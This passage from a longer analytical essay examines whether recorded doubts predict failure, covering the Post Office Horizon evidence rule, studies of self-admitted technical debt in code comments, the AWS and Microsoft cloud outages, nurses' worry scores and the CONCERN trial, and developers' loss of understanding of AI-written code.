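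A sub-postmaster therefore had to raise a real doubt about Horizon before the prosecution had to prove it was reliable. The best grounds for doubt were in ICL Pathway's library and fault log, and few defendants could have known what to ask for. Even the transaction records were hard to get. Holmes said his staff expected to retrieve perhaps one or two sets a month, and at first the company normally kept the data for only 18 months. He gave witness statements for several investigations, but none dealt with whether Horizon had bugs.

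It is less certain that the old rule would have saved them, because courts had made it easy to satisfy. In 1993 the House of Lords accepted a store detective's word that a shop's tills were working. Fujitsu might have found someone willing to give the same assurance about Horizon, though anyone who had read the October 1999 audit would have had difficulty doing so.

The presumption was not the only obstacle. Prosecutors have a duty to disclose material that could help the defence, and when the Court of Appeal quashed 39 convictions in 2021, it relied heavily on the Post Office's failures to investigate and disclose problems with Horizon. One of those convictions was that of Seema Misra, who was sent to prison in 2010 while pregnant. The jury in her case had evidence from an engineer who knew the system, Gareth Jenkins of Fujitsu, who stated for her trial that no outside system could alter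 a branch's accounts without the user's awareness and authorisation. According to the BBC's *What we learned from IT expert at Post Office inquiry*, he later accepted that he had known remote access was possible, but said he had believed it was rare and left a visible trail. He had based this on "informal chats" with colleagues. McDonnell testified that he had twice tried to persuade Jenkins in the 1990s that EPOSS needed a layer to check its messages, and that Jenkins had said nothing was wrong with the design. This is McDonnell's recollection, but a jury that heard only from Jenkins would not have known of any disagreement between the two engineers.

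In 2024 Parliament passed an act that quashed hundreds of the remaining convictions at once, but it did not change the rule of evidence. The Ministry of Justice consulted on changing the presumption from January to April 2025. It suggested limiting any reform to software-generated evidence and excluding routine material such as text messages, digital photographs and breath-test readings. The presumption was still in force when Sir Wyn published his first volume that July.

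## Software records: code comments and outage reports

The Horizon task force recorded its doubts in an internal document that outsiders first saw more than twenty years later. Other programmers record theirs in code comments, which are notes to human readers that the computer ignores. Open-source projects publish these comments with the code and a dated history of every change. Researchers can therefore start from an admission, look for faults that came after it, and compare the results with code from the same project that carries no such admission.

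### What programmers admit in comments

The "debt" in self-admitted technical debt is a shortcut that saves time now but creates more work later. In 2014 Aniket Potdar and Emad Shihab published a study of 101,762 code comments from four large projects, listing 62 phrases that programmers use to admit to such shortcuts. The phrases include "hack", "fixme", "this isn't very solid", "probably a bug" and "fix this crap".

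In most of the phrases, programmers report a defect or apologise for poor work, but in a few they come closer to admitting that they no longer understand the code. Examples are "hope everything will work", from a programmer who cannot predict what the code will do, and "unknown why we ever experience this", from one who cannot explain its existing behaviour. A comment such as "no idea why this works" would be the clearest admission.

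Comments in which programmers admit to not understanding the code are probably rare. *Examining the Impact of Self-admitted Technical Debt on Software Quality* (Wehaibi, Shihab and Guerrouj, 2016) searched five open-source projects for the 62 phrases and found them in 24,175 of 1,041,881 comments, or 2.3%. Admissions of not understanding the code, which the paper did not count separately, must be a smaller share, unless programmers usually word them in ways the list misses. In 2015, Maldonado and Shihab sorted about 33,000 comments by whether the problem lay in design, defects, documentation, requirements or tests. Design was the most common type, and they had no category for code that its author did not understand. Most of what researchers know about admissions in comments therefore concerns code whose authors knew what was wrong with it.

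### Five projects, then forty

Wehaibi and colleagues studied the web browser Chromium, the web server Tomcat, and Hadoop, Spark and Cassandra, which store or process large amounts of data. For each file, they calculated the share of changes that were repairs, which they identified by words such as "fix" or "crash" in the programmers' descriptions. They also traced each repaired line back to its last change before someone reported the fault, and assumed that this change had introduced the fault.

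| Project | Files with an admission | Share of repairs, compared with other files (−1 to 1) | Fault-introducing changes that touched such files | Fault-introducing changes that did not |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chromium | 10.4% | 0.41 | 9.3% | 26.9% |
| Hadoop | 18.6% | −0.56 | 4.7% | 30.7% |
| Spark | 20.1% | −0.22 | 5.6% | 34.6% |
| Cassandra | 16.0% | −0.40 | 7.5% | 25.0% |
| Tomcat | 10.2% | 0.09 | 5.3% | 20.2% |

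A positive number in the third column means that files with an admission tended to need a larger share of repairs than other files. These files needed a larger share in Chromium and, barely, in Tomcat, but a smaller share in the other three projects. The paper concluded there was no clear trend.

The gap between the last two columns may mean only that fewer changes touched files with admissions. According to the paper, about 10% of the changes that touched such files in Chromium later caused a fault, compared with about 27% of other changes. That would be a strong result, and the opposite of what most programmers would expect. But the paper describes first picking out all the fault-introducing changes and then dividing them into two groups, so the percentages may be shares of all changes rather than shares of each group.

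The file comparison also doesn't quite test prediction, because the researchers labelled files by the comments in a recent release but counted repairs over each file's whole history, so some of the repairs came before the comment. They also compared files before and after the comment appeared, and in all five projects repairs made up a larger share of changes afterwards. They note that files may develop this way regardless of the comments.

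The clearest finding was that changes touching files with admissions were harder to make. In every project, they altered more lines in more files, spread over more directories. This fits Naur's view that lost understanding shows when someone tries to alter a program. But the finding is also partly a product of the method, because the researchers put a change in this group if even one of the files it touched had an admission. In Chromium, about one file in ten had one, so a change to ten files picked at random would include at least one such file about two-thirds of the time. Large changes would therefore tend to be in this group even if the admissions were unrelated to how hard the code was to change.

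Wehaibi's (2017) master's thesis, *On the Relationship Between Self-Admitted Technical Debt and Software Quality*, extended the work to 40 Apache Software Foundation projects. This time he divided each file's repairs by its lines of code, and files with admissions generally had fewer repairs per line than other files. Contrary to the earlier result, changes that touched files with admissions introduced more future faults than other changes, although several projects were exceptions. The bias towards large changes could also explain this result, since a change to many files has more chances to break something.

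Wehaibi also tested whether a machine could have found the same code without the comments. He used a standard formula to find "god classes", parts of a program that do too much of its work and are complex and entangled with the rest. The files that the formula flagged and the files with admissions overlapped by only 11% to 34%, so the programmers were mostly marking different code. Neither set of files had more repairs per line than the rest.

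### A better forward test

A file can contain hundreds of methods, which are named blocks of code that each do one job. When a study classifies whole files, an admission in one method marks the entire file as doubtful, including the parts its author was happy with. *Evidence is All We Need* (Chowdhury, Kidwai and Asaduzzaman, 2024) avoided this problem by following 774,051 individual methods in 49 projects written in Java. It compared methods whose first version contained an admission with methods that never contained one. The admission therefore came before any repair the study counted, which makes this a fairer test of prediction than the file studies.

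Programmers often fix a fault and tidy up unrelated code in the same change, so a method changed in a repair may not have been faulty. The paper uses three definitions of a faulty method to allow for this. The likelihood ratios in the last column are rough calculations from the paper's percentages and the number of methods in each group.

| Which later repairs counted | Faulty, with an admission | Faulty, without one | Likelihood ratio |
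|---|---|---|---|
| Any change described with a word such as "fix" or "error" | 39.6% | 21.3% | 2.3 |
| Clearer descriptions, at most five methods changed | 3.5% | 1.1% | 3.0 |
| Clearer descriptions, only one method changed | 1.2% | 0.46% | 2.5 |

On all three definitions, methods that began with an admission were more likely to need repair. The link is about as strong as the one for the invented complaints in the first section, and stronger than the safety surveys' 1.4. Most faulty methods, however, had no admission. Only 4.4% of all the methods had one, and by the same rough calculation those methods made up between 8% and 13% of the faulty ones.

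However, the comparison does not account for method length. Methods with admissions were longer (about 60% had more than ten lines, compared with 20% of the others), more complex and harder to read. Longer code has more places for a fault. If length alone explained the gap in the table's first row, methods of more than ten lines would have to be about five times as fault-prone as shorter ones, which is plausible. To explain the gap in the last row, they would have to be more than twenty times as fault-prone, which is less plausible. But this calculation treats an 11-line method the same as a 300-line one, so length may explain more than it suggests. Comparing methods of equal length and complexity would show how much the comments themselves help predict faults.

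### Why the studies disagree

Code size probably explains much of the conflict. Chowdhury and colleagues compared whole methods regardless of length and found more faults where there were admissions. Wehaibi divided by lines of code and found fewer faults per line. His correction may go too far, because a single repair gives a tiny file a very high rate per line. God classes, which are large by nature, also had fewer repairs per line than other files, though few programmers would consider them safer.

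Extra care may also make admissions look less predictive than they are, just as repairs at Toledo might have hidden a survey's accuracy. A programmer who writes "probably a bug" has noticed the problem and warned the next person to be careful, whereas a problem nobody has noticed gets no comment. Chowdhury and colleagues cite a finding that reviewers accept code with such comments less often than other code, so the examples that reach a published program may have been inspected more closely. Neither group of researchers measured this care.

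Programmers are slower to remove the problem. Chowdhury and colleagues found that about 61% of admissions in methods at least two years old had never been removed. A fifth of those that were removed had lasted more than 1,000 days. Programmers may have neglected the shortcuts, or they may have known that many of them were harmless. Chowdhury and colleagues also note that researchers looked for a link between these comments and time pressure and found no evidence of one, so the comments are not simply complaints about deadlines.

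Even rare admissions might be worth finding when they concern security. *What Can Self-Admitted Technical Debt Tell Us About Security?* (2024) examined 8,812 admissions in code comments, descriptions of changes and discussions of problems. In 201 of them, or 2.3%, programmers had pointed to a security weakness. These weaknesses were of 25 types, eight of which appear on a well-known list of the 25 most dangerous. Programmers do, then, sometimes name serious weaknesses, but the study did not compare this code with code that had no such admissions, so it does not show how well they predict an attack.

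In a survey of 222 open-source programmers, many said they left these notes to help colleagues spot unreliable code, but they also considered it risky because attackers can read the notes too. That reason for keeping quiet applies to any warning that describes how to break a system that is still running, and it is unrelated to fear of a manager.

### Faults that nobody knew about

Roughly nine in ten of the faulty methods had no admission beforehand. Richard Cook, an anaesthetist who studied accidents in hospitals and later in computing, gave a reason to expect this in his 1998 paper *How Complex Systems Fail*. He argued that complex systems always contain many small faults, which change as people repair and alter the systems. A system keeps working despite its faults until several combine, as in Perrow's theory.

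In March 2017 Cook and other researchers met engineers from companies including IBM and the online marketplace Etsy to compare outages they had experienced. The report of the meeting, known as STELLA after a snowstorm that hit New York at the time, introduced the term "dark debt". The name refers to dark matter, which astronomers detect only by its effects. Dark debt is a weakness that nobody recognises when they create it, unlike technical debt, which is visible at least to the programmer who takes the shortcut. It lies in how parts of a system interact under unusual conditions, and it stays hidden until that interaction causes a failure.

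If most serious outages come from dark debt, no programmer could have left a comment about the specific fault. An engineer could still have said, truthfully and in advance, that she did not know how two systems would behave together if one slowed down. People also apply the term after an outage, usually on the word of the team that missed the fault, so others may have known about it. The sensor problem in the 737 MAX would have looked like dark debt to anyone who had not seen the engineers' e-mails.

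### Amazon, October 2025

Late on 19 October 2025, services began failing at the Northern Virginia data centres of AWS, the Amazon business that rents computing power and storage to other companies. The disruption lasted over 14 hours. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* describes in unusual detail how it began.

DynamoDB is a database that many of Amazon's other services depend on. Programs find it by looking up its address in DNS, the internet's address book. A program called the Planner regularly drew up a new plan of which addresses to list. AWS ran three copies of another program, the Enactor, to put these plans into effect, so that if one copy broke down, the others could carry on. Before applying a plan, each copy checked once that the plan was newer than the one in force.

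That night one Enactor ran unusually slowly. While it was working through its list, a second Enactor applied a much newer plan and started deleting old ones. The slow Enactor then reached the database's main address in the region. Its check was out of date by now, so it replaced the new plan with its own old one. The second Enactor's clean-up then deleted this plan because it was many generations old. That removed every address for the database in the region and left the automation unable to install another plan, so engineers had to make the repair by hand.

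Each program did what its designers intended, and the fault needed precise timing to appear. AWS calls it a latent defect that arose from an "unlikely interaction", which closely matches the description of dark debt. But acting on an outdated check is a well-known programming mistake called "time of check to time of use". A specialist who had reviewed the Enactor with that mistake in mind might have found the defect. AWS does not mention whether anyone did such a review.

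The summary's account of the recovery is closer to an admission of ignorance. Engineers had restored the database's addresses by 2:25 in the morning, but the system that manages Amazon's physical servers then had to reconnect to all of them at once. The attempts took so long that they timed out, and each failure added more work to the queue. AWS writes that there was "no established operational recovery procedure" for this. Its engineers tried several remedies before they began limiting new work and restarting selected machines at 4:14, and the system had caught up by 5:28.

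Engineers could have known that this procedure was missing without foreseeing the faulty timing. If someone had asked an engineer a month earlier how to restart the system after it lost contact with every server, she could have said that she did not know.

### Microsoft, November 2026

On 12 November 2026 most users of Exchange Online, Microsoft's business email service, lost access to their mailboxes in an outage that lasted almost 24 hours. Microsoft's *Preliminary Post Incident Report* (2026), dated three days later, traces the outage to a new defect in a fix that engineers had prepared for the gateway servers, which pass traffic between users and services such as email. Under certain loads, the defect made many tasks on a server wait for the same internal resource until the server ran out of memory and processing power and stopped responding.

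Microsoft began installing the fix in July and rolled it out worldwide over several weeks, watching for problems. None appeared for more than three months. The company had also tested the gateways under heavy load, but mostly on weaker machines, which it expected to fail first. This defect was worse on newer, more powerful machines. The Horizon task force had feared this kind of fix.

Several ordinary events had to combine to trigger the defect. About fifteen hours before the outage, an automatic system moved traffic from Teams, Microsoft's chat and meeting service, onto the gateways that Exchange Online used. Nearly 14% of the gateways' capacity was already out of service. Then American offices opened and traffic rose to its daily peak. As servers stopped responding, the traffic system sent their users to healthy servers, as designed, and those servers then failed under the extra load. In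 less than two hours the defect had spread through the whole fleet, and at the worst point more than 80% of the servers were unresponsive. Another fault prevented the partitions from containing the failure.

This outage closely matches what Perrow called interactive complexity and tight coupling. Engineers would usually undo recent updates, but that did not help because the faulty one was months old, and restarted servers failed again under the waiting traffic.

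Some signs appeared before the collapse. Isolated servers failed during those fifteen hours, and automated systems dealt with them. According to The Straits Times' *Microsoft bug undetected since July triggered worldwide outage* (2026), Microsoft had little idea then that a larger problem was developing. Perrow's operators had alarms to switch off, but here the automation meant that nobody had to look at the failures. An engineer who had looked might have been unable to explain them.

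### What a company leaves out of its own report

Neither AWS's summary nor Microsoft's preliminary explanation of the cause mentions any employee who had expressed doubts beforehand. This is weak evidence that nobody had, because companies write these postmortems to tell customers what broke and how they will prevent it from happening again. AWS promises to cover the extent of the problem, what contributed to it and what the company has done about the risks. A company could cover all of this completely and honestly without reading employees' old chats.

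Companies also have reason to leave warnings out of outage reports, because a warning would embarrass them in front of the customers they hope to reassure and might help anyone planning to sue. The warnings about Challenger, the 737 MAX and Horizon became public because official inquiries obtained internal records and questioned witnesses. If ICL Pathway had written a summary for the Post Office in 2000, it probably would not have quoted its own task force.

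Even technical details can change between versions of an outage report. Microsoft's preliminary report attributed the missing server capacity to an unrelated issue the day before, while the company's *Post Incident Report* (2026), issued five days later, attributed it to planned maintenance.

Internal documents from the Microsoft outage show how much more a company may know. According to Reuters' *Microsoft declares 'Code Red' after historic outage, internal memos show* (2026), responders exchanged more than 11,000 messages in 11 separate chats while struggling to maintain a shared understanding of what they thought was happening and what they had decided. Landymore's *Microsoft Declares “Code Red” After Disastrous Outage* (2026) reports that one vice president compared the situation to the "fog of war" because the data they needed was scattered across different tracking systems. The people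 responsible for the system were describing a loss of understanding during the outage itself, so their statements cannot have predicted it.

Another memo mentions a wider internal review of the organisational and structural problems that let the failure do so much damage, according to *Microsoft declared a "code red." Here's what that actually means* (Castro, 2026). If anyone raised those problems before November, that review is more likely to mention it than a report for customers.

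There may also have been no warning to suppress. A specific report of Microsoft's defect seems unlikely, since the faulty fix had run worldwide for months without a symptom and anyone who had found the defect would have had every reason to remove it. More general doubts are more plausible. Whoever chose the machines in Microsoft's test laboratory knew that they were weaker than many of those in service, and somebody at Amazon probably knew that no one had written instructions for restarting the server manager from scratch. These people may not have thought such gaps worth mentioning, and large cloud companies must have many that never lead to an outage.

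Finding an old message about either gap would therefore not show whether such admissions predict failure. AWS publishes its summaries only after failures with broad and serious effects, so even a complete set would include no systems that had avoided such failures for comparison. The companies could make that comparison themselves, since both presumably keep dated records of their code, comments and fault reports, much as the open-source projects do. They could mark every component whose engineers had written that they did not understand it, match each with an unmarked component of similar size and complexity, and count the later outages in each group.

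## Hospital nurses: recorded worry as a predictor of patient decline

Hospital researchers already make the comparison that cloud companies could make with their own records. They ask nurses how worried they are about every patient on a ward, including those who seem well, and then count how many patients at each level of worry get worse. Cases accumulate quickly in hospitals. *Capturing early signs of deterioration* (Douw, Huisman-de Waal and colleagues, 2017) reports 102 serious declines among 3,522 patients on three surgical wards in one hospital, while the space shuttle had two losses in 135 flights.

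### What nurses mean by worry

Many hospitals have a rapid response team, a group with intensive-care skills that comes to an ordinary ward when a patient is getting worse. Staff usually call the team when vital signs such as pulse, breathing rate and blood pressure cross set limits. Many hospitals also combine these readings into an early warning score. Some hospitals let nurses call the team only because they are worried. Byrne, Massey and colleagues (2025) note in *When Nurses Worry* that what counts as worry is not always clear.

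*Nurses' worry or concern and early recognition of deteriorating patients* (Douw, Schoonhoven and colleagues, 2015) reviewed 18 studies to find out what nurses were reacting to, and sorted the 37 signs it found into ten groups. Most were signs a colleague could also observe, such as new pallor, restlessness or a patient no longer being able to speak in full sentences. But one group, "knowing without a rationale", covered gut feelings that nurses could not explain. "It's not just the numbers," said one nurse quoted in *Nurses' Perceptions of Their Non‐Technical Skills*.

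That resembles an engineer's admission that she cannot explain what a system is doing. But the nurse is usually comparing the patient with a normal state that she knows well, so she has not lost her understanding in the same sense. None of the five studies that analysed actual calls to emergency teams found a gut feeling without a rationale among the recorded reasons. Nurses may not call on a feeling alone, or they may give a more presentable reason when they do.

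### How well stated worry predicts decline

Douw's team turned nine of the groups into a checklist, the Dutch-Early-Nurse-Worry-Indicator-Score, which nurses filled in once a shift and whenever they were worried. A standard measure of prediction is the chance that a score ranks a patient who later declines above one who does not, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Worry alone reached 0.81, slightly below the 0.86 of an early warning score that used only vital signs. Worry, the checklist and vital signs together reached 0.91. Douw's team also found that worry was more common among patients who later declined while their vital signs had changed only slightly, and these are the patients a vital-signs score is most likely to miss.

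*Combining the Nurse Intuition Patient Deterioration Scale* (Haegdorens, Lefebvre and colleagues, 2024), a Belgian study, compared a similar checklist with the National Early Warning Score, a widely used British score for vital signs. The study followed 313 patients for 24 hours. Ten of them died, needed an emergency resuscitation call or had an unplanned transfer to intensive care. The likelihood ratios below were calculated from the study's counts.

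| | Nurses' checklist | Vital-signs score |
|---|---|---|
| Patients flagged, of the 10 who declined | 9 | 3 |
| Patients flagged, of the 303 who did not | 22 | 8 |
| Sensitivity (share of declines flagged) | 90% | 30% |
| Specificity (share of other patients not flagged) | 93% | 97% |
| Likelihood ratio of a flag | 12 | 11 |

A flag from either the nurses' checklist or the vital-signs score raised the odds of decline by about the same factor, but the checklist missed fewer declines. When the checklist raised no flag, the odds of decline fell to about a ninth, whereas the absence of a vital-signs flag reduced them by only about a quarter. However, the checklist's result rests on flagging nine of only ten declines, which is compatible with a true sensitivity as low as about 55%. Nurses filled in the form when they had time or felt worried, so the 313 patients were not a random sample.

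A larger American study, *The fifth vital sign?* (Romero-Brufau, Gaines and colleagues, 2019), used no checklist. It asked nurses on four wards at the Mayo Clinic in Minnesota to rate their worry about each patient from 0 to 4 at the start of every shift, and to update the rating if it changed. The nurses returned 93% of the expected forms, covering 31,159 patient shifts. The likelihood ratio for a move to intensive care within 24 hours was 17.8 for a rating of 3 or 4, and 40.4 for a rating of 4. By comparison, the ratio was about 1.4 for the safety surveys at industrial sites and between 2 and 3 for admissions in code comments.

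Most of the strongest worries were false alarms if judged by transfers. The paper puts the ordinary risk of a transfer at 0.15% per patient per day, and the risk after a rating of 4 at 5.8%. Its counts suggest a higher ordinary risk of about 0.7% a day (76 transfers in 31,159 eight-hour shifts). That would raise the risk after a rating of 4 to about 23%, so more than three in four such patients would still have stayed on the ward. Many of them were nevertheless getting worse. Reviewers who did not know the ratings read the records of 492 suspected declines and agreed with the nurse in 77% of them. They agreed more often with nurses who had over a year's experience (79%) than with newer ones (68%).

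The nurses also influenced the outcome they were predicting. A worried nurse calls a doctor, who may then send the patient to intensive care, so some transfers happened because of the worry. This inflates the likelihood ratios. If the doctor's treatment spares the patient a transfer, a correct worry looks like a false alarm, as would a correct warning about a refinery that was then repaired. Nurses who raised their rating to 4 called a doctor or another prescriber 98% of the time, but that person came to the bedside in only 43% of cases.

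In *Surgical ward nurses' responses to worry* (2018), nurses recorded worry 605 times about patients whose vital signs were normal, but called the doctor only 62 times, or about once in ten. More than half of those calls led to treatment that the patient needed.

### How CONCERN infers worry from behaviour

Sarah Rossetti, a nurse and informatics researcher at Columbia University, and her colleagues built CONCERN (Communicating Narrative Concerns Entered by RNs, or registered nurses), a system that infers nurses' worry without asking them about it. It uses hospital software records, which show how nurses' behavior changes when they are uneasy.

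A worried nurse might check a patient's vital signs every two hours when ward policy asks for every six, or hold back a scheduled dose of metoprolol, which slows the heart, because the patient's heart rate is near 60 instead of the usual 90. *Real-time surveillance system for patient deterioration* (Rossetti, 2024) gives both examples. According to CU Anschutz's *Nurses power AI model to improve care of hospitalized patients*, one of the strongest signals in the team's early work was simply that a measurement existed at an odd hour, such as a white blood cell count at two in the morning. Colleagues rarely see these signs. On paper charts, nurses could circle a worrying number in red or clip a coloured sheet to the front, but *Healthcare Process Modeling to Phenotype Clinician Behaviors* points out that electronic records offer nothing as noticeable.

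Every hour, CONCERN processes the past 24 hours of each patient's record. It picks out checks and notes beyond the normal routine, actions such as the withheld dose, and entries at unusual times. Because routines differ, it uses separate models for different circumstances, such as a patient five hours into an intensive-care stay on a Friday night. The models estimate the risk of decline over the next 24 hours, and the software places a green, yellow or red icon beside the patient's name in the list that every nurse and prescriber on the ward sees after logging in. Clicking the icon shows which factors produced the risk score and how the score has changed over up to three days.

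Rossetti's team trained the models on 217,166 hospital stays from 2015 to 2019. The training identified patterns of record-keeping that came before declines, but it did not identify which nurses were worried. A nurse may check a patient more often because a doctor ordered it, and an overworked nurse may check less often than she would like. Calling the result "concern" is therefore an interpretation, though a reasonable one.

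### The trial

CONCERN is one of the few systems of its kind to have been tested in a randomised trial. In *Multisite Pragmatic Cluster-Randomized Controlled Trial of the CONCERN Early Warning System*, Rossetti, Dykes and colleagues (2024) randomly assigned 74 wards and intensive care units in four hospitals in the north-eastern United States to two equal groups. Staff in one group saw the scores for a year, and the other group served as a control without them. The analysis covered 60,893 hospital stays and excluded patients in palliative care or with orders not to resuscitate. *Nature Medicine* published the trial in April 2025.

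| Outcome | With CONCERN (33,024 stays) | Usual care (27,869 stays) | Reported difference after adjustment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Death | 181 | 265 | 35.6% lower risk |
| Sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection | 1,461 | 1,578 | 7.5% lower risk |
| Unanticipated transfer to intensive care | 505 | 377 | 24.9% higher risk |
| Average stay | 157.9 hours | 172.7 hours | 11.2% shorter |

The 35.6% refers to the risk of death at any given moment among patients still in hospital who had had none of the trial's other events. The plausible range is 22% to 47%. The figure for length of stay is less certain, because the paper's adjusted ratio of 0.914 and the average hours in the table both imply stays about 8.6% shorter. Rates of cardiac arrest and readmission did not clearly differ.

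On the CONCERN units, 0.55% of patients died, compared with 0.95% on the others. NEJM Journal Watch calculates from this that using the system for 250 patients would prevent one death. This probably overstates the benefit slightly, because the usual-care group happened to contain 12 intensive care units and the CONCERN group only nine. The raw percentages are not adjusted for this difference, but the 35.6% figure is.

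The rise in transfers to intensive care does not necessarily mean that patients were harmed, because a transfer is a treatment as well as the bad outcome that worry predicted in the Mayo study. Rossetti and her colleagues think that staff who saw a yellow or red icon moved patients sooner, while intensive care could still help them. The fall in deaths fits that explanation. Some of the extra transfers may also have been unnecessary, and every extra transfer takes up a scarce bed. Peter Liu, commenting on the trial for other physicians, advised hospitals to add intensive-care capacity before adopting such a system.

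The extra transfers could also have lowered the recorded number of deaths in the CONCERN units, because the analysis followed each patient only to the first event. If a patient moved unexpectedly to intensive care and died there a week later, the trial recorded a transfer and no death. This effect is probably too small to explain the result. On the raw counts, the CONCERN units had about 0.18 percentage points more transfers and 0.40 points fewer deaths. If death was equally likely after transfer in both groups, the extra transfers could account for less than half of the gap in deaths, even if every one of those extra patients died.

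Columbia University's *CONCERN Early Warning System (EWS)* summarises two later analyses in which the same team looked at what happened to patients after transfer. Among 1,013 unanticipated transfers from ordinary wards, patients from CONCERN wards died less often than those from other wards. This eases the concern about hidden deaths, but it would also happen if the icons had led doctors to transfer patients who were less ill. In the other analysis, of 54 patients who developed sepsis, those who moved to intensive care soon after their score rose were more likely to survive, and everyone who moved more than 36 hours after the rise died. Because the group was small and was examined after the trial, this result can only suggest that speed mattered.

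### What nurses' behaviour adds to vital signs

The trial compared CONCERN with usual care, not with a similar icon driven by vital signs alone, so it cannot show how much of the benefit came from reading nurses' behaviour. *Enhancing prediction of inpatient deterioration by combining clinical and nurse concern features* (Wan, Abdelrahman and colleagues, *JAMIA Open*, June 2026) addressed the prediction part of this question. The researchers used the records of 63,285 intensive-care patients from 208 American hospitals and tried to predict death or cardiac arrest 12 hours ahead. One model used a simple vital-signs score, another used only how often nurses had recorded observations, and a third used both. The F-measure in the last column combines the two percentages beside it into a single score, where 1 is perfect.

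| Data in the model | Declines flagged | Flags followed by a decline | F-measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vital signs | 24% | 12% | 0.16 |
| How often nurses recorded observations | 23% | 19% | 0.19 |
| Both | 28% | 26% | 0.25 |

The number of times nurses checked a patient, without the findings, predicted decline at least as well as the vital signs did. Adding this count to the vital signs more than doubled the share of flags that were correct. All three models still missed more than 70% of declines. The comparison also somewhat favours the nurses' data, because the researchers fitted the two models that used it to past patients but used the vital-signs score with a fixed cut-off. The records had no clock times, so this system was simpler than CONCERN. The results may not apply to ordinary wards, where staff check patients less often. *Machine learning on asynchronous clinical pages to predict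 clinical deterioration* found a similar gain with the messages clinicians send one another, which predicted decline better when combined with a standard score.

### How far the comparison with engineering holds

Nurses have an advantage over engineers because they see many patients and usually learn within days whether a worry was justified. Romero-Brufau and colleagues suggest that people learn to recognise patterns they cannot put into words through this kind of repeated, rapid feedback. An engineer may spend a career on one system that never fails, so she has little chance to learn which of her doubts matter. Her system may also fail in a way nobody has seen before, as in Perrow's normal accidents, whereas sepsis and respiratory failure are familiar in every hospital.

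Disasters in engineering are also much rarer than deaths in hospital, which makes them harder to study and predict. The CONCERN trial needed about 61,000 hospital stays to observe 446 deaths. A comparable engineering trial would have to randomly assign dozens of space agencies or refineries and wait for a few hundred disasters, which is not feasible. When failures are that rare, most warnings will not be followed by one, even with a likelihood ratio of 40. The hospital results therefore show that people close to the work can detect trouble before the instruments do, but they cannot be used to estimate a likelihood ratio for engineers.

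Hospitals also have a routine for responding to a warning. A doctor can examine the patient, give oxygen, fluids or antibiotics, and arrange a bed in intensive care. Rodney Rocha's team had no equivalent routine when it could not tell what condition Columbia's wing was in, and Rocha had to beg for pictures.

The value of having a response ready does carry over, because prediction alone has done little for patients. Vital-signs scores predict decline fairly well, but *Unplanned transfers from wards to intensive care units* reports that systematic reviews and randomised trials have found no clear benefit from using them. Its explanation is that a score helps only if it adds to what staff can already see and they can act on it. Results look better where the alert itself summons help. *Effect of an automated notification system for deteriorating ward patients* (Subbe, Duller and Bellomo, 2017)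 describes a British hospital where a system sent abnormal vital signs straight to the rapid response team. Deaths fell from 173 among 2,139 patients to 147 among 2,263. *Automated alert and activation of medical emergency team using early warning score* reports a fall in deaths from 38.5% to 27.2% among much sicker patients. Both studies compared one period with an earlier one, so other changes at the hospitals may have contributed.

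CONCERN left each hospital's rules for calling help unchanged, so a warning can save lives without a new rule. But those wards already had teams to call and beds to use. An engineering organisation without an equivalent would have to decide in advance how to respond when an engineer reports that she cannot explain a system's behaviour. Since most such reports will be false alarms, the first step, like a visit to the bedside, has to be easy enough to take every time.

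Looking for doubt in what people do, as well as in what they say, should also work outside hospitals, since people often act on doubts they don't report. The sub-postmaster whose own paper report exposed an error in Horizon's data was doing much the same as a nurse who takes extra readings. Software teams' distrust of code similarly shows in how they handle it. The method fails where people have become used to a danger. Operators at Texas City had grown used to overfilling the tower, so their behaviour would probably have shown nothing unusual.

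People may also keep records differently once they know software analyzes them. Rossetti and her colleagues planned to update CONCERN every three months in case nurses did this, but a review at the first hospital group showed no need, so they used the same version throughout. Nurses had little reason to hide their extra checks, since recording them could only bring their patients more attention. But an engineer could be tempted to stop recording extra tests that might delay a launch.

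## Engineers who cannot explain AI-written code or trained models

Many software developers say they understand their programs less well than they did before AI wrote so much of the code. They are admitting that they lost an understanding they once had, and such admissions were rare in the files of Boeing and BP. Engineers who train AI models say instead that they never fully understood how a trained model gets from a question to an answer.

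When developers admit that they can't explain AI-written code, the admission may be true of only some programs. The same admission about trained models applies to every large model, including those that work well.

### What developers write about their own understanding

A February 2026 blog post by Margaret-Anne Storey, a software researcher at the University of Victoria in Canada, brought the term "cognitive debt" into wider use. That October, Tavantzis, Trinkenreich and colleagues (2026), in *Cognitive Debt in the GenAI Era*, reviewed practitioners' writing on the subject. They searched Google and sites such as LinkedIn, Medium and Reddit for phrases like "cognitive debt" and "loss of understanding" alongside terms for AI coding tools, and added articles they already knew of. From 135 candidates, they kept the 76 relevant ones that scored at least 5 out of 10 for qualities such as the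 writer's expertise and evidence. Individual practitioners wrote 58 of these, and companies published 11.

The clearest sign the writers describe is a developer who cannot explain code she has just added to the product, even though it passes every test. In subtler cases, engineers avoid parts of the system they no longer trust, paste an error message into a chatbot without first guessing at the cause, or find it easy to add features but "inexplicably hard" to debug a function from six months ago. Some teams blame messy code when the real trouble is that nobody understands it. Several writers stress that this lack of understanding stays hidden until someone has to change the software or repair it in a hurry. Naur made the same point about dead programs in 1985.

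The writers propose several ways to detect the problem. Some would track figures that many companies already collect, such as how long a team takes to recover from a failure and what share of its changes cause one. One would count how often a team withdraws code because nobody understood an unusual case. Another would track the share of a system's rules whose reasons nobody knows. A third proposes a quarterly audit in which a team picks the files that change most often, notes which ones AI wrote, and tests whether two engineers can explain each file. Only the audit tests understanding directly. Recovery times and failed changes can be measured only after something has gone wrong, so they can confirm an admission but cannot replace it as a warning.

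Tavantzis and colleagues decline to estimate how common cognitive debt is. They also do not report how many of the 76 sources mention each sign, because people who blog about AI may be unusually keen on it or unusually hostile to it. The sources may also underrepresent developers who understand their AI-written code. These developers have little reason to write about understanding it, and the search terms would probably have missed their articles if they did.

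A survey can include developers who would never write such an article. *Why Johnny Can't Vibe* (Latif, Raihan and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 116 people in Bangladesh, mostly professional developers. The researchers recruited them through their own contacts and Facebook groups. Of the respondents, 93.1% agreed that AI had at least once solved a problem for them in a way they did not understand, and 99.1% had accepted AI-written code that later turned out to have a subtle bug.

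Because 93% of developers make this admission, it can barely help predict which of them will have a serious failure. Even if every developer who later had a serious failure had made it, the likelihood ratio would be only about 1.08.

A question about how carefully respondents read AI-written code divided them more evenly and was more informative. Only a quarter said they read every line thoroughly before running it. The more carefully people said they read, the less often they reported accepting code that proved faulty (correlation −0.53). But each person answered both questions in the same sitting, and people who think of themselves as careful may also remember fewer mistakes.

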